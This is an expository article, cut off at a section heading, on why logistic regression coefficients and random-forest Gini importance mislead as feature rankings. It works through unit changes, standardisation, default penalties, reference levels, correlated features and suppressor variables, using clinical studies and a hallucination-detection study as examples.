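# Limits of logistic regression coefficients and random-forest impurity importance as explanations of classifiers

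## What a feature ranking is and what it may be asked to explain

A feature ranking orders a statistical model's input variables by a number that represents how much each one matters. Researchers most often publish these rankings to explain a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, such as patients who will die in hospital and patients who will survive. Two especially common measures are the size of a variable's coefficient in a logistic regression and its mean decrease in impurity (MDI, often called Gini importance) in a random forest. Both are easy to obtain and easy to misread, partly because "matters" can mean several things.

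### From features to a prediction

*Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) introduces the task with a medical example, in which the aim is to find a rule from data on past patients. The rule predicts a new patient's condition from measurements, called features, such as age, sex, blood pressure and history. An algorithm fits the rule to a training set of cases whose class is already known. Researchers keep back other cases as a test set, to see how well the rule works on patients not used in the fitting.

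In *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital*, Rodea-Montero, Rodríguez-Alcántar and Armenta-Medina (2025) used 45,011 discharge records from a Mexican hospital, 4.17% of them for patients who died there. They fitted several classifiers to 16 features on 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.989 on the training set and 0.898 on the test set. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is chance.) The AUC was lower on the test set because the forest had overfitted, learning some chance patterns specific to the training patients.

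A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, called its coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of the positive class. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the classes in the training set most probable. Medical papers usually report the exponential of a coefficient, called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds increase by 50% for each one-unit increase in the feature while the other features stay fixed.

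A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests. Each node holds one test, such as whether age exceeds 60, and the result sends a case left or right until it reaches an end node, or leaf. The prediction is the most common class among the training cases in that leaf. To grow the tree, the algorithm searches at each node for the feature and threshold that leave the two resulting groups least mixed. Impurity, usually the Gini index, measures how mixed a group is. Scornet (2020) points out in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that single trees are unstable, since a slight change to one training case can alter the whole structure.

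Random forests are a remedy for this. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, defined a forest as a collection of randomised trees that each cast one vote for a class. Each tree is grown on its own sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, and only a few randomly chosen features are considered at each node. Each sample leaves out about a third of the cases, and these out-of-bag cases can serve as a test set for that tree. A forest can be much more accurate than its individual trees. On a letter-recognition task, Breiman's individual trees were wrong 19.8% of the time and the forest 3.5%. However, a person can follow one tree from top to bottom but hardly several hundred, and importance scores are an attempt to make up for this loss of readability.

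### What a published ranking looks like

*Risk factors associated with colorectal adenomas and the formulation of prediction models* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly typical case. The researchers used records of 2,437 patients with bowel polyps to try to tell adenomas, which can turn into cancer, from non-neoplastic polyps, which are not tumours. They fitted logistic regressions and a random forest of 500 trees. The table shows both sets of numbers side by side. The TyG index is a blood measure that combines triglycerides and fasting glucose.

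| Feature | Odds ratio in the multivariable logistic regression | MDI in the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.868 (56.5 years or over) | 89.83 |
| TyG index | 1.271 (8.562 or over) | 86.22 |
| LDL cholesterol | none significant | 76.92 |
| Sex | 1.621 (male) | 13.19 |
| Smoking history | none significant | 8.18 |

Age ranks first in both columns, but the orders differ after that, with sex second by odds ratio and fourth by MDI. Median LDL cholesterol did not differ significantly between the adenoma group (2.99 mmol/L) and the control group (2.97 mmol/L; P = 0.724), yet its MDI score is nearly six times that of sex. Yu and colleagues suggest that the bias of tree algorithms toward continuous variables may explain the low scores of sex and smoking.

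A feature ranking looks just as clear for a weak classifier as for a strong one, so it also helps to know how well the classifier performed. The logistic model that Yu and colleagues built on these five features had an AUC of 0.607 on the validation patients, not far above chance.

The scale of the scores varies between papers because some software rescales MDI so that the scores of all features sum to one. In *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, the leading features are alkaline phosphatase at 0.128, haemoglobin at 0.117 and urea at 0.107. Researchers then tend to compare the order with what doctors already believe. *Machine learning-based hybrid risk estimation system (ERES) in cardiac surgery*, which concerns deaths after heart operations, ranks creatinine, a marker of kidney function, far ahead of every other feature and calls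 this consistent with clinical knowledge. That may well be right, but the check is lenient because a clinician could find a plausible reason for the rise of almost any laboratory value.

These numbers are appealing largely because they require little or no extra computation. The coefficients are part of the fitted logistic regression. The forest algorithm already calculates how much each split reduces impurity when choosing splits, and MDI adds up those reductions. According to the *rfVarImpOOB vignette*, the documentation of a package for forest importance scores, MDI is the default in most random-forest software. Both methods give one number per feature, which is easy to show in a bar chart. Louppe gives a more serious reason for wanting such numbers. For practitioners outside machine learning, understanding a result is often as important as its accuracy, and they have trouble trusting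 a procedure whose results seem to come from nowhere.

Coefficient rankings came with logistic regression, which statisticians were using long before machine learning took it up. Impurity rankings grew out of decision trees. *Classification and Regression Trees*, published by Breiman and colleagues in 1984, set out the standard tree-growing algorithm and already included a measure of variable importance. Breiman's 2001 paper on forests instead measured importance by scrambling a feature and recording how much the error rose. Scornet credits the impurity measure for forests, which most users now get by default, to a text that Breiman wrote a year later.

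### Three questions behind one list

Readers bring three questions to a feature ranking, often without saying which one they mean: what the fitted model uses, what in the data is associated with the class, and what would change the outcome if someone intervened. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these questions by defining what makes a feature irrelevant to each.

For the model question, a feature is irrelevant if changing it, with everything else fixed, never changes the prediction. This depends only on the fitted function, so one could check it without patient records.

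The data question is about the world that produced the records, regardless of the model fitted to them. Here a feature is irrelevant if its value gives no information about the class. That can mean no information on its own or none beyond what the other features supply, and a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not the other. Raskutti and colleagues use an example equivalent to tossing two fair coins, where the class is positive when exactly one lands heads. Neither toss alone helps predict the class, but the two together determine it.

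The intervention question is whether setting a feature to a different value from outside would change the probability of any outcome. If it would not, the feature is irrelevant in this sense. Answering this from observational data requires further assumptions about causes. Raskutti and colleagues give the conditions under which a randomised experiment can answer it. If chance alone determines which value each patient gets, the feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no effect on it.

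The answers can differ even in simple cases. Suppose a dataset holds the same laboratory value in two columns, and a model gives half the weight to each. The model uses both columns, although either one could be removed from the dataset without losing information. Or suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Once blood pressure is in the dataset, the drug adds no information about strokes, but giving or withholding it still changes who has a stroke.

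*xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, also distinguishes between studying one fitted model, the learning algorithm across many fresh training samples, and the population itself. A bar chart of importance scores in a paper usually comes from one fitted model, even though the sentence under it usually makes a claim about the population. Ewald and Bothmann (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, hold that importance scores give insight into the process behind the data only under certain conditions, and that choosing the right score for the purpose still takes expert knowledge.

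A logistic regression does not use a feature whose coefficient is zero, so a coefficient of zero has a clear place in this scheme. MDI is harder to place. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that it does not measure any single notion of relevance, since it can reflect association with the class, redundancy among features and the way the algorithm happens to choose its splits.

Hospital test orders illustrate the differences. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict survival about three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race, but not for the test's result, patients for whom a doctor had ordered a white blood cell count had 1.45 times the odds of death. The hour of the test was also informative, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Of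 the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm.

A classifier may have the hour of a test among its features. Whether it uses the hour depends on how it was fitted and on its other features, and a good importance measure should show whether it does. In the data, the hour is strongly associated with death. Agniel and colleagues compared the timing of tests with their results for 174 types of test, and timing was the better predictor in 118. But moving a blood draw from 4 am to 4 pm would not cure any patient. Ordering the test might even help slightly by revealing an infection, although patients who have the test ordered are more likely to die.

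The hour can still be a good feature. Agniel and colleagues object to treating such traces of hospital routine as noise, because the traces carry information about how ill the patient is. A high rank for the hour would mislead only someone who read it as advice on treatment.

The Mexican hospital data could be misread in the same way. Rodea-Montero and colleagues found that the admitting service and whether the patient had come from the hospital's own outpatient clinic had high importance in both the logistic regression and the random forest. Of the survivors, 93.37% had come from the clinic, compared with 36.88% of those who died. They interpret this to mean that patients without earlier clinic contact tend to arrive in a worse state and with less known history. Sending an emergency patient to the clinic first would presumably do harm.

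A ranking that answers only the model question is useful for finding faults in the model. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained classifiers to predict death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes, using 422,534 admissions. On the test set, the AUC was 0.976 for logistic regression and 0.971 for a random forest. But the top feature in the forest's Gini ranking was the code for a palliative care encounter, which had an odds ratio of 98 in the logistic regression. Hospitals finalise diagnostic billing codes only after discharge, too late for a doctor to act on the prediction. Test-set accuracy could not have exposed this fault, because the test records contained the same codes, but the rankings make it easy to see. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models of events within a single admission and found that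 37 used codes of this kind.

### One score for the whole model, or an account of one case

Coefficients and MDI both measure global importance, giving each feature one score for a whole model and dataset. A local explanation describes how the features of one case led to its prediction. In the polyp study, the score for age is 89.83 whether a patient is 35 or 80, so neither patient can learn from it how age affected their own predicted risk.

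Permutation importance often appears beside coefficients and MDI. It is the loss of accuracy when an analyst shuffles a feature's values across cases, which breaks the feature's link with the class but keeps its overall distribution. This global measure developed from a shuffling procedure in Breiman's 2001 paper. Breiman tried the procedure on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, with party as the class and 16 votes as the features. Shuffling one vote tripled the error. A forest with that vote as its only feature was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as a forest with all 16.

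A SHAP value is a feature's contribution to one prediction, averaged over all orders in which features can be added. Because the value is specific to that prediction, the same feature can raise one patient's predicted risk and lower another's. Each patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and a baseline, commonly the average prediction.

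## How logistic regression coefficients are computed and why units change their order

In symbols, the logistic regression model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of the positive class, x₁ to xₖ are the feature values of one case, b₁ to bₖ are the coefficients, and b₀ is a constant. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ.

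An invented model predicts death in hospital from three features. Age has a coefficient of 0.04 per year, and creatinine has one of 0.7 per milligram per decilitre (mg/dL). A flag for a rare diagnosis (1 if the patient has it, 0 otherwise) has a coefficient of 1.2.

### How the coefficients come out of the data

For each training case, the model assigns a probability to the actual outcome, p if the patient died and 1 − p if the patient survived. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all cases, and fitting looks for the coefficients that maximize it. Software works with the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the sum of y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) over all cases, where y is 1 for a death and 0 for a survival. No formula gives the best coefficients directly, so the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The log-likelihood has no local maximum other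 than the global one, so the search can't get stuck at a worse solution.

At the maximum of the likelihood, the sum of y times x over all cases equals the sum of p times x, for every feature. For example, if 200 patients have the flag and 50 of them died, the predicted risks of those 200 patients add up to exactly 50.

A one-unit rise in a feature adds its coefficient b to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e^b. In the example, the odds ratio is 1.04 per year of age, 2.01 per mg/dL of creatinine and 3.32 for the flag. The ratios multiply over several units, so a ten-year increase in age multiplies the odds by 1.49.

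The change in probability depends on the starting probability. The flag raises a 2% risk to 6.3%, a 50% risk to 76.9%, and a 90% risk to 96.8%. For small changes in a feature, the probability moves by about b × p(1 − p) per unit, which is largest at p = 0.5, so one more year of age adds at most about one percentage point. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg*, which describes software for epidemiologists, warns that clinicians often misinterpret odds ratios and that an odds ratio ignores how common the exposure is. The second problem matters a good deal for the flag because it is rare.

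### One model, three orders

Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. A one-unit rise in µmol/L is therefore 88.4 times smaller, so the coefficient becomes 0.7 / 88.4 = 0.0079. Every patient's predicted risk stays the same. The table also shows the standardised coefficient, the coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation.

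| Feature | Standard deviation | Coefficient, creatinine in mg/dL | Coefficient, creatinine in µmol/L | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 years | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 mg/dL | 0.7 | 0.0079 | 0.35 |
| Diagnosis flag | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

The order by raw coefficient is flag, creatinine, age. Changing creatinine's unit moves it below age. Standardising reverses the original order, so the flag comes last although it has the largest odds ratio in the model.

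The flag drops in the ranking because it is rare. A 0/1 feature with a share q of ones has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.14 when q is 2%. The size of a standardised coefficient is the standard deviation, across the dataset, of the feature's term in the weighted sum. The flag's term is zero for 98% of patients, but for the other 2% it adds as much to the log-odds as 30 years of age. A hospital that wants to know what separates its patients in general could reasonably care more about age, while a doctor treating someone with the diagnosis would care about the flag.

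Less practical units make it obvious that the raw order is arbitrary. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) reports a linear regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The coefficient is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

More familiar units also change the order. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, fits a linear model to the wages of 534 American workers in 1985. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, but when each coefficient is multiplied by its variable's standard deviation, age, experience and education rank highest. The guide then says the scaled coefficients are safe to compare. This is too generous, because age and experience are strongly correlated and their coefficients are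 unstable.

### Common scales and what they cost

Standardising the features removes the dependence on units but makes the coefficients harder for clinicians to use. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, object that a standardised coefficient no longer shows how a change in the feature, in its own units, affects the outcome. Papers can avoid this problem by also reporting each feature's standard deviation, because dividing the standardised coefficient by it recovers the original coefficient.

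Gelman raises a different objection, about features with two values. A flag with equal numbers of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of 0.5. One standard deviation is then half the distance between having the condition and not having it, and no two patients differ by that amount. Gelman proposes dividing numeric features by two standard deviations and leaving two-valued ones unchanged. In the hospital example, this gives coefficients of 1.20 for age, 0.70 for creatinine and 1.20 for the flag, which moves from last place to a tie for first.

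That tie depends on leaving the flag unscaled. If it were also divided by two standard deviations, its coefficient would be only 0.34. Neither method establishes how much a rare diagnosis should count. Gelman acknowledges in a footnote that the two methods agree for an evenly split feature but diverge for a rare one, and that comparing 0 with 1 could overstate a rare feature's importance.

The method does correct rankings in which numeric features look weak only because their units are small. Gelman applied it to a logistic regression that predicts whether a New York City apartment has rodents. On the original scale, the number of physical defects had a coefficient of 0.49, slightly smaller in magnitude than the coefficients of two indicators for residents' ethnicity (0.51 and −0.56). After rescaling, the coefficient for defects was 1.47, and the coefficients for the ethnicity indicators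 had not changed.

Some researchers rank features by the z-statistic instead, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A change of units multiplies both by the same factor, so the z-statistic stays the same. But it measures the strength of the evidence that a coefficient differs from zero, which depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect. Suppose the hospital data cover 10,000 patients with risks near 10% and the three features are uncorrelated. The z-statistics are then roughly 18 for age, 10.5 for creatinine and 5 for the flag, the same order as the standardised coefficients. With four times as many patients, they would all double, although the effects would be no larger.

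Correlation between features can make the ranking by standardised coefficient differ from the ranking by z-statistic. The university teaching note *Which variables have the biggest effect?* points out that the usual standardised coefficient combines a coefficient that describes a change in one feature with the others fixed and a standard deviation that describes how much the feature varies when the others are free to vary. A consistent version would use only the part of the feature's variation that the other features cannot predict. In linear regression, the coefficient's standard error is inversely proportional to that quantity, so the corrected ranking is the ranking by t-statistic, the linear model's counterpart of the z-statistic.

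An analyst can also compare features on the probability scale instead of the log-odds scale, by raising each feature by a chosen amount for every case and averaging the changes in predicted probability. Gelman and Pardoe develop measures of this kind, averaged over the distribution of the features in a population, in *Average predictive comparisons for models with nonlinearity, interactions, and variance components*. In a group of patients who all start at 10% risk, adding the flag raises the average risk by 17.0 percentage points, a 15-year increase in age raises it by 6.8 points, and a 0.5 mg/dL increase in creatinine raises it by 3.6 points. Readers can understand these numbers without knowing what odds are. However, the analyst still has to choose the 15 years and the 0.5 mg/dL, and a group with a different starting risk would give different averages.

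Researchers can also split a numeric feature at a threshold, as Yu and colleagues did in the polyp study when they compared patients aged 56.5 or over with younger ones. All features then run from 0 to 1, but the model treats a patient of 57 and a patient of 85 as the same age, and the coefficient depends on the threshold.

### The objection from epidemiology

Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, rejected standardised coefficients as measures of effect, mainly because they mix a feature's effect with its spread in the sample. If a second hospital uses the same model but admits only patients aged 70 to 80, spread evenly over those years, the standard deviation of age is 2.9 years and its standardised coefficient is 0.12, below the flag's 0.17. A year of age still has the same effect on the log-odds.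 In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients carry the flag, the flag's standardised coefficient would be 0.48 instead of 0.17.

Sander Greenland returned to the argument in an exchange with Gelman on Gelman's blog post *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn* (2019). Greenland wrote that scaling by standard deviations makes estimates depend on "arbitrary aspects of the sample", such as an age restriction. Gelman answered that the sample's standard deviation approximates that of a population. Greenland asked whether that population was the county, the state, the nation or the world, since most clinical studies enrol the patients they can get.

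Greenland has the stronger argument on causal questions. A drug's effect per milligram should not shrink because a study happened to use a narrow range of doses, and Gelman conceded in 2007 that standardising solves neither causal questions nor comparisons between datasets. But Greenland limited the complaint to epidemiology and related causal research, and explicitly excluded classifiers built only to predict. If the question is which features spread the predictions apart in one dataset, the answer should take each feature's spread into account. It would be a mistake to apply the resulting order to another hospital or to read it as a list of causes.

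### When units change the fit itself

So far, changing units has altered the ranking but not the predictions. It can alter both once the software adds a penalty, a term that discourages large coefficients and so keeps them from becoming extreme when data are scarce. An L2 penalty, or ridge, subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. An L1 penalty, or lasso, uses the sum of their absolute values instead and can set some coefficients to exactly zero. Many users apply a penalty without choosing to. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies an L2 penalty by default, with a strength setting of C = 1.0, and users must set C to infinity to turn it off.

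At that default, the penalty on a coefficient is half its square. For creatinine, the penalty is 0.245 in mg/dL and about 0.00003 in µmol/L. In grams per litre, the same effect needs a coefficient of 70, which has a penalty of 2,450. With the 10,000 patients assumed above, the penalty would barely change the first two coefficients but would shrink the third from 70 to roughly 1.5, so a classifier given creatinine in grams per litre would nearly stop using it.

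Gelman therefore recommends scaling the features before applying a penalty. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) builds this into a default method that first gives every numeric feature a standard deviation of 0.5. Greenland's objection is stronger here, because the spread of the sample now affects the fitted effects and not just their presentation. If age has a wide range, scaling by its standard deviation makes the penalty shrink the effect per year more. A wide range also means age can distort the other coefficients more, so the extra shrinkage occurs when precise adjustment for age matters most.

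Scaling also affects some features more than others. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, studied how penalties affect two-valued features in linear regression. If features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, an L2 penalty of strength λ multiplies the true coefficient of an unscaled feature by nq(1 − q) / (nq(1 − q) + λ), where n is the number of cases and q is the share of ones. With 1,000 cases and λ = 20, an evenly split feature keeps 93% of its coefficient, while a feature with 2% ones keeps 49%. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the shrinkage equal under L2, but L1 requires dividing by the variance. Both corrections make the estimates for features with few ones noisier.

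Larsson and Wallin also simulated 500 cases with 1,000 two-valued features, of which 20 had a true coefficient of 1. Without scaling, the L1 estimate for the most unbalanced of the 20, which was 99% ones, was consistently zero. On the real dataset triazines, they compared standardising with dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. The five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero when divided by their largest absolute value instead. Their theory does not cover logistic regression, but penalties act on its coefficients in the same way, so scaling probably affects them too.

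### The reference level of a categorical feature

A categorical feature such as the route of admission has no unit, but its coefficients depend on a similar choice, the reference level. Software usually picks one level as the reference and creates a 0/1 column for each of the others. Each coefficient is then a difference in log-odds from the reference. Suppose that, compared with planned admissions, emergencies have a coefficient of 1.0 and transfers from other hospitals 1.1. With emergencies as the reference, planned admissions have −1.0 and transfers 0.1. Transfers now have the smallest coefficient in absolute value instead of the largest, although every prediction is the same. The z-statistics also change because they test different comparisons.

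Readers need to know the reference category to interpret such a list, but often cannot find it. *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024) cites a finding that fewer than half of recent social science publications reported it.

When coefficients are penalised, the choice of reference level can also change the fitted model, not just its presentation. *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) explains that an L1 penalty shrinks each level toward the reference, so the choice of reference affects which levels keep a nonzero coefficient. Because that choice is usually arbitrary, the paper concludes that such a selection is "not really meaningful". When the levels are groups of people, the reference is often the dominant group, and *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and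 interactions* (2026) warns that the penalty then suppresses differences from that group. The paper accepts shrinkage toward a natural reference, such as the control group of a trial, but otherwise favours a coding that shrinks each group's effect toward the average over the groups. For penalties that treat all levels of a feature as one block, *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) proposes penalising the feature's centred contribution to the weighted sum instead of its coefficients, because that contribution is the same under every coding.

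### Odds ratios per unit in a study of hallucination detection

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained classifiers to recognise hallucinations, fluent statements by a language model that are false or unsupported. They passed each text through a second language model and recorded the probability it gave to every token (a word or piece of a word). From these they computed four features:

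- the lowest probability of any token in the text
- the average probability of the tokens
- the largest gap between the most likely token and the token actually used
- the smallest gap between the most and least likely tokens at any position

All four features range from 0 to 1. Quevedo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with scikit-learn's default settings, took the exponential of each coefficient, and read the result as the factor by which the odds are multiplied when the feature increases by one unit. For summaries, with probabilities from GPT-J, the average token probability had an odds ratio of 1,956.69.

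One unit here is the feature's entire possible range, so the odds ratio compares a text whose tokens all have probability 0 with one whose tokens all have probability 1. No two real summaries differ by that much. The odds ratio is 2.1 for a difference of 0.1 in average probability and 1.08 for a difference of 0.01. Features that share a range from 0 to 1 are not necessarily on a common scale, because one may vary over most of that range and another over a tiny part of it. Quevedo and colleagues do not report the features' standard deviations, so readers cannot standardise the coefficients themselves.

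They also looked mainly for large odds ratios, but a ratio far below 1 is an equally strong effect in the other direction. On question answering, they called the smallest gap consistently the most relevant feature, but its coefficient was the largest in absolute value for only three of the seven language models. With Gemma, for example, the smallest gap had an odds ratio of 21.5 (a coefficient of 3.1), while the largest gap had an odds ratio of 0.0004 (a coefficient of −7.8).

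Quevedo and colleagues also trained a small neural network on one feature at a time. The table lists its accuracy for each feature next to the coefficients for question answering with GPT-J, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Feature | Odds ratio per unit | Absolute coefficient | Accuracy of the network with this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 223.04 | 5.4 | 0.62 |
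| Largest gap | 0.006 | 5.1 | 0.72 |
| Lowest probability | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Average probability | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.69 |

The feature with the largest coefficient was the least useful on its own. The comparison is inexact because the network is a different model and a coefficient describes a feature's role alongside the other three. On summaries, the two methods agreed about the average probability, which alone gave the network an accuracy of 0.98.

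The default penalty may explain part of the disagreement. The lowest probability in a text is usually close to zero, so this feature probably varies very little and would need a very large coefficient to affect the predictions. An L2 penalty prevents such a large coefficient, which would be consistent with the feature's odds ratios of about 1.0 in most of the fits. Quevedo and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the network's results because the logistic regression was the less accurate classifier.

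## Correlated features and the weights of a logistic regression

If two features nearly always rise together, few training cases show what happens when one rises and the other stays fixed. Their coefficients are then hard to interpret, even when the model predicts well.

Correlation is most extreme when two features are identical. Suppose the invented hospital dataset contains the creatinine column twice. The model adds b₁x + b₂x, which equals (b₁ + b₂)x, so only the sum of the two coefficients affects the predictions. If creatinine had a coefficient of 0.7 as a single column, then 0.7 and 0, 0.35 and 0.35, or even 5.7 and −5.0 give every patient the same predicted risk. All these pairs have the same likelihood, and more data would not distinguish them. Without a penalty, software either drops one column or returns an arbitrary pair.

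An L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between the two copies of creatinine because this gives the smallest sum of squares. The sum is 0.245 for the even split, 0.49 for weights of 0.7 and 0, and 57.49 for weights of 5.7 and −5.0. The even split changes the ranking of the features. The standardised coefficient of creatinine falls from 0.35 to 0.175 per copy, about level with the rare diagnosis flag at 0.17. With a third copy it would be 0.12, and creatinine would rank last.

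An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. When two copies of a feature share a total weight of 0.7, that sum is 0.7 for every split without a negative coefficient. The penalty therefore rules out 5.7 and −5.0 but doesn't favor any of the nonnegative splits over the others. A common fitting algorithm starts at zero and updates one coefficient at a time, so the first copy it updates gets all the weight and the other stays at zero. If the copies differ slightly, L1 tends to keep the one that predicts slightly better in that sample, and a new sample may reverse the choice. Ranking the features by coefficient would make one copy look essential and the other worthless.

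### Near-copies, unstable sizes and reversed signs

Near-copies are more common than exact copies. With near-copies, there is a single best pair of coefficients, but the data determine it imprecisely. The variance inflation factor is the number by which the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient. For two features with correlation r, it is 1/(1 − r²). With more features, r² becomes the share of one feature's variance that all the others together can predict. At r = 0.95 the factor is 10.3, so the standard errors are 3.2 times as large as they would be without the correlation. The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression, where cases with a predicted risk near 50% get more weight.

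Suppose a study of 1,000 patients with risks near 10% includes creatinine and a second kidney marker, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. Their true standardised coefficients are 0.20 and 0.15, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.34. In about 60% of such studies, one of the two estimated coefficients would be negative, wrongly suggesting that poor kidney function protects patients. The weaker marker would rank above the stronger one in 47% of studies.

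The sum of the two coefficients is much more certain, with a standard error of only 0.11, because when one estimate is too high, the other is too low by nearly the same amount. The study can therefore show that kidney function matters, but not which marker matters more. Reporting the two markers as a group would be more accurate than ranking them. An L2 penalty reduces the variance of the estimates by pulling them towards each other. Dropping one marker also reduces the variance of the other's coefficient, but it changes what that coefficient represents, as leaving out any relevant feature does.

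### A large weight on a feature without a signal

With more patients, the estimated coefficients of two nearly identical features would eventually stabilize. But no amount of data prevents the misreading caused by a suppressor, which is a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the sex-specific baseline. Sex then has a nonzero coefficient, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease.

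Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) worked through a case with two features in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They wrote for researchers who train classifiers on brain recordings and interpret the weights as a map of the brain activity involved, which could lead a surgeon who relied on the map to cut in the wrong place.

The features x₁ and x₂ stand for two measurement channels, such as electrodes. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only x₁ differs between the classes. Within each class, both features follow a normal distribution with this covariance matrix:

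Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the covariance of −0.30 corresponds to a correlation of −0.77. When classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, the log-odds are exactly a weighted sum of the features. The best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives:

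w = Σ⁻¹(3, 0) = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] × (3, 0) = (7.14, 14.29)

These weights are proportional to (1, 2), so x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁. A logistic regression with enough data would learn them. Yet the true correlation between x₂ and the class is zero, and it was only 0.04 in the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew.

The weight on x₂ is large because x₂ helps cancel noise in x₁. Within a class, x₁ falls by 2 on average for each one-unit rise in x₂ (−0.30/0.15 = −2), so adding 2x₂ to x₁ removes the part of the noise in x₁ that is predictable from x₂. This reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the class means 3 apart. The best classifier using x₁ alone misclassifies 6.9% of cases, and the best one using both features misclassifies 1.0%.

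Standardising reduces the weight of x₂ but does not remove it. Over both classes together, the standard deviations are 1.81 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂, so the standardised weight of x₂ is 2 × 0.39 / 1.81, or about 43%, of the standardised weight of x₁. Much of this reduction occurs because the gap between the class means widens the spread of x₁. Standardising by the standard deviations within one class instead gives 77%.

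### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weights of a classifier a filter, because they extract the class from the features and suppress everything else. An activation pattern describes the opposite direction, namely how strongly each feature reflects the signal that the filter extracts. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix times the weights:

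Σ × (1, 2) = (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0)

This is proportional to (1, 0), so x₂'s entry in the pattern is zero. Each entry is the covariance between one feature and the model's weighted sum. For x₂, the positive part from its own weight exactly cancels the negative part from its correlation with x₁. Strictly, the formula uses the covariance over all cases, including the difference between the classes, which changes 0.42 to 2.67 but leaves the zero unchanged.

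| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the class in the sample | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Weight, relative to x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Standardised weight, relative to x₁ | 1 | 0.43 |
| Activation pattern, relative to x₁ | 1 | 0 |

The activation pattern also gives identical columns the same value. Both copies of creatinine have the same covariance with the model's output, no matter how the fit divides the weight between them.

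The pattern has drawbacks for a table of clinical features, though. Like raw coefficients, covariances depend on units. Electrodes share a unit, but age and creatinine do not. Using correlations instead removes the units, but a feature then scores lower if it contains a lot of noise. The pattern may also add little to a much simpler analysis. Haufe and colleagues show that for a linear classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the class, which an analyst can calculate without fitting a model.

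A larger simulation used 100 datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 64 features arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The class signal was in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a strong distractor was in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The correlation between the weights of the fitted logistic regressions and the true signal pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. For the activation patterns computed from the same models, it was between 0.96 and 0.99.

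All three sets of weights were large in the upper-right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable from one dataset to the next, and Haufe and colleagues note that they would have differed significantly from zero in a statistical test. Penalties helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. An L1 penalty can make the weights sparse, but the model may still need a suppressor to predict well.

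### Which other explanation methods credit suppressors

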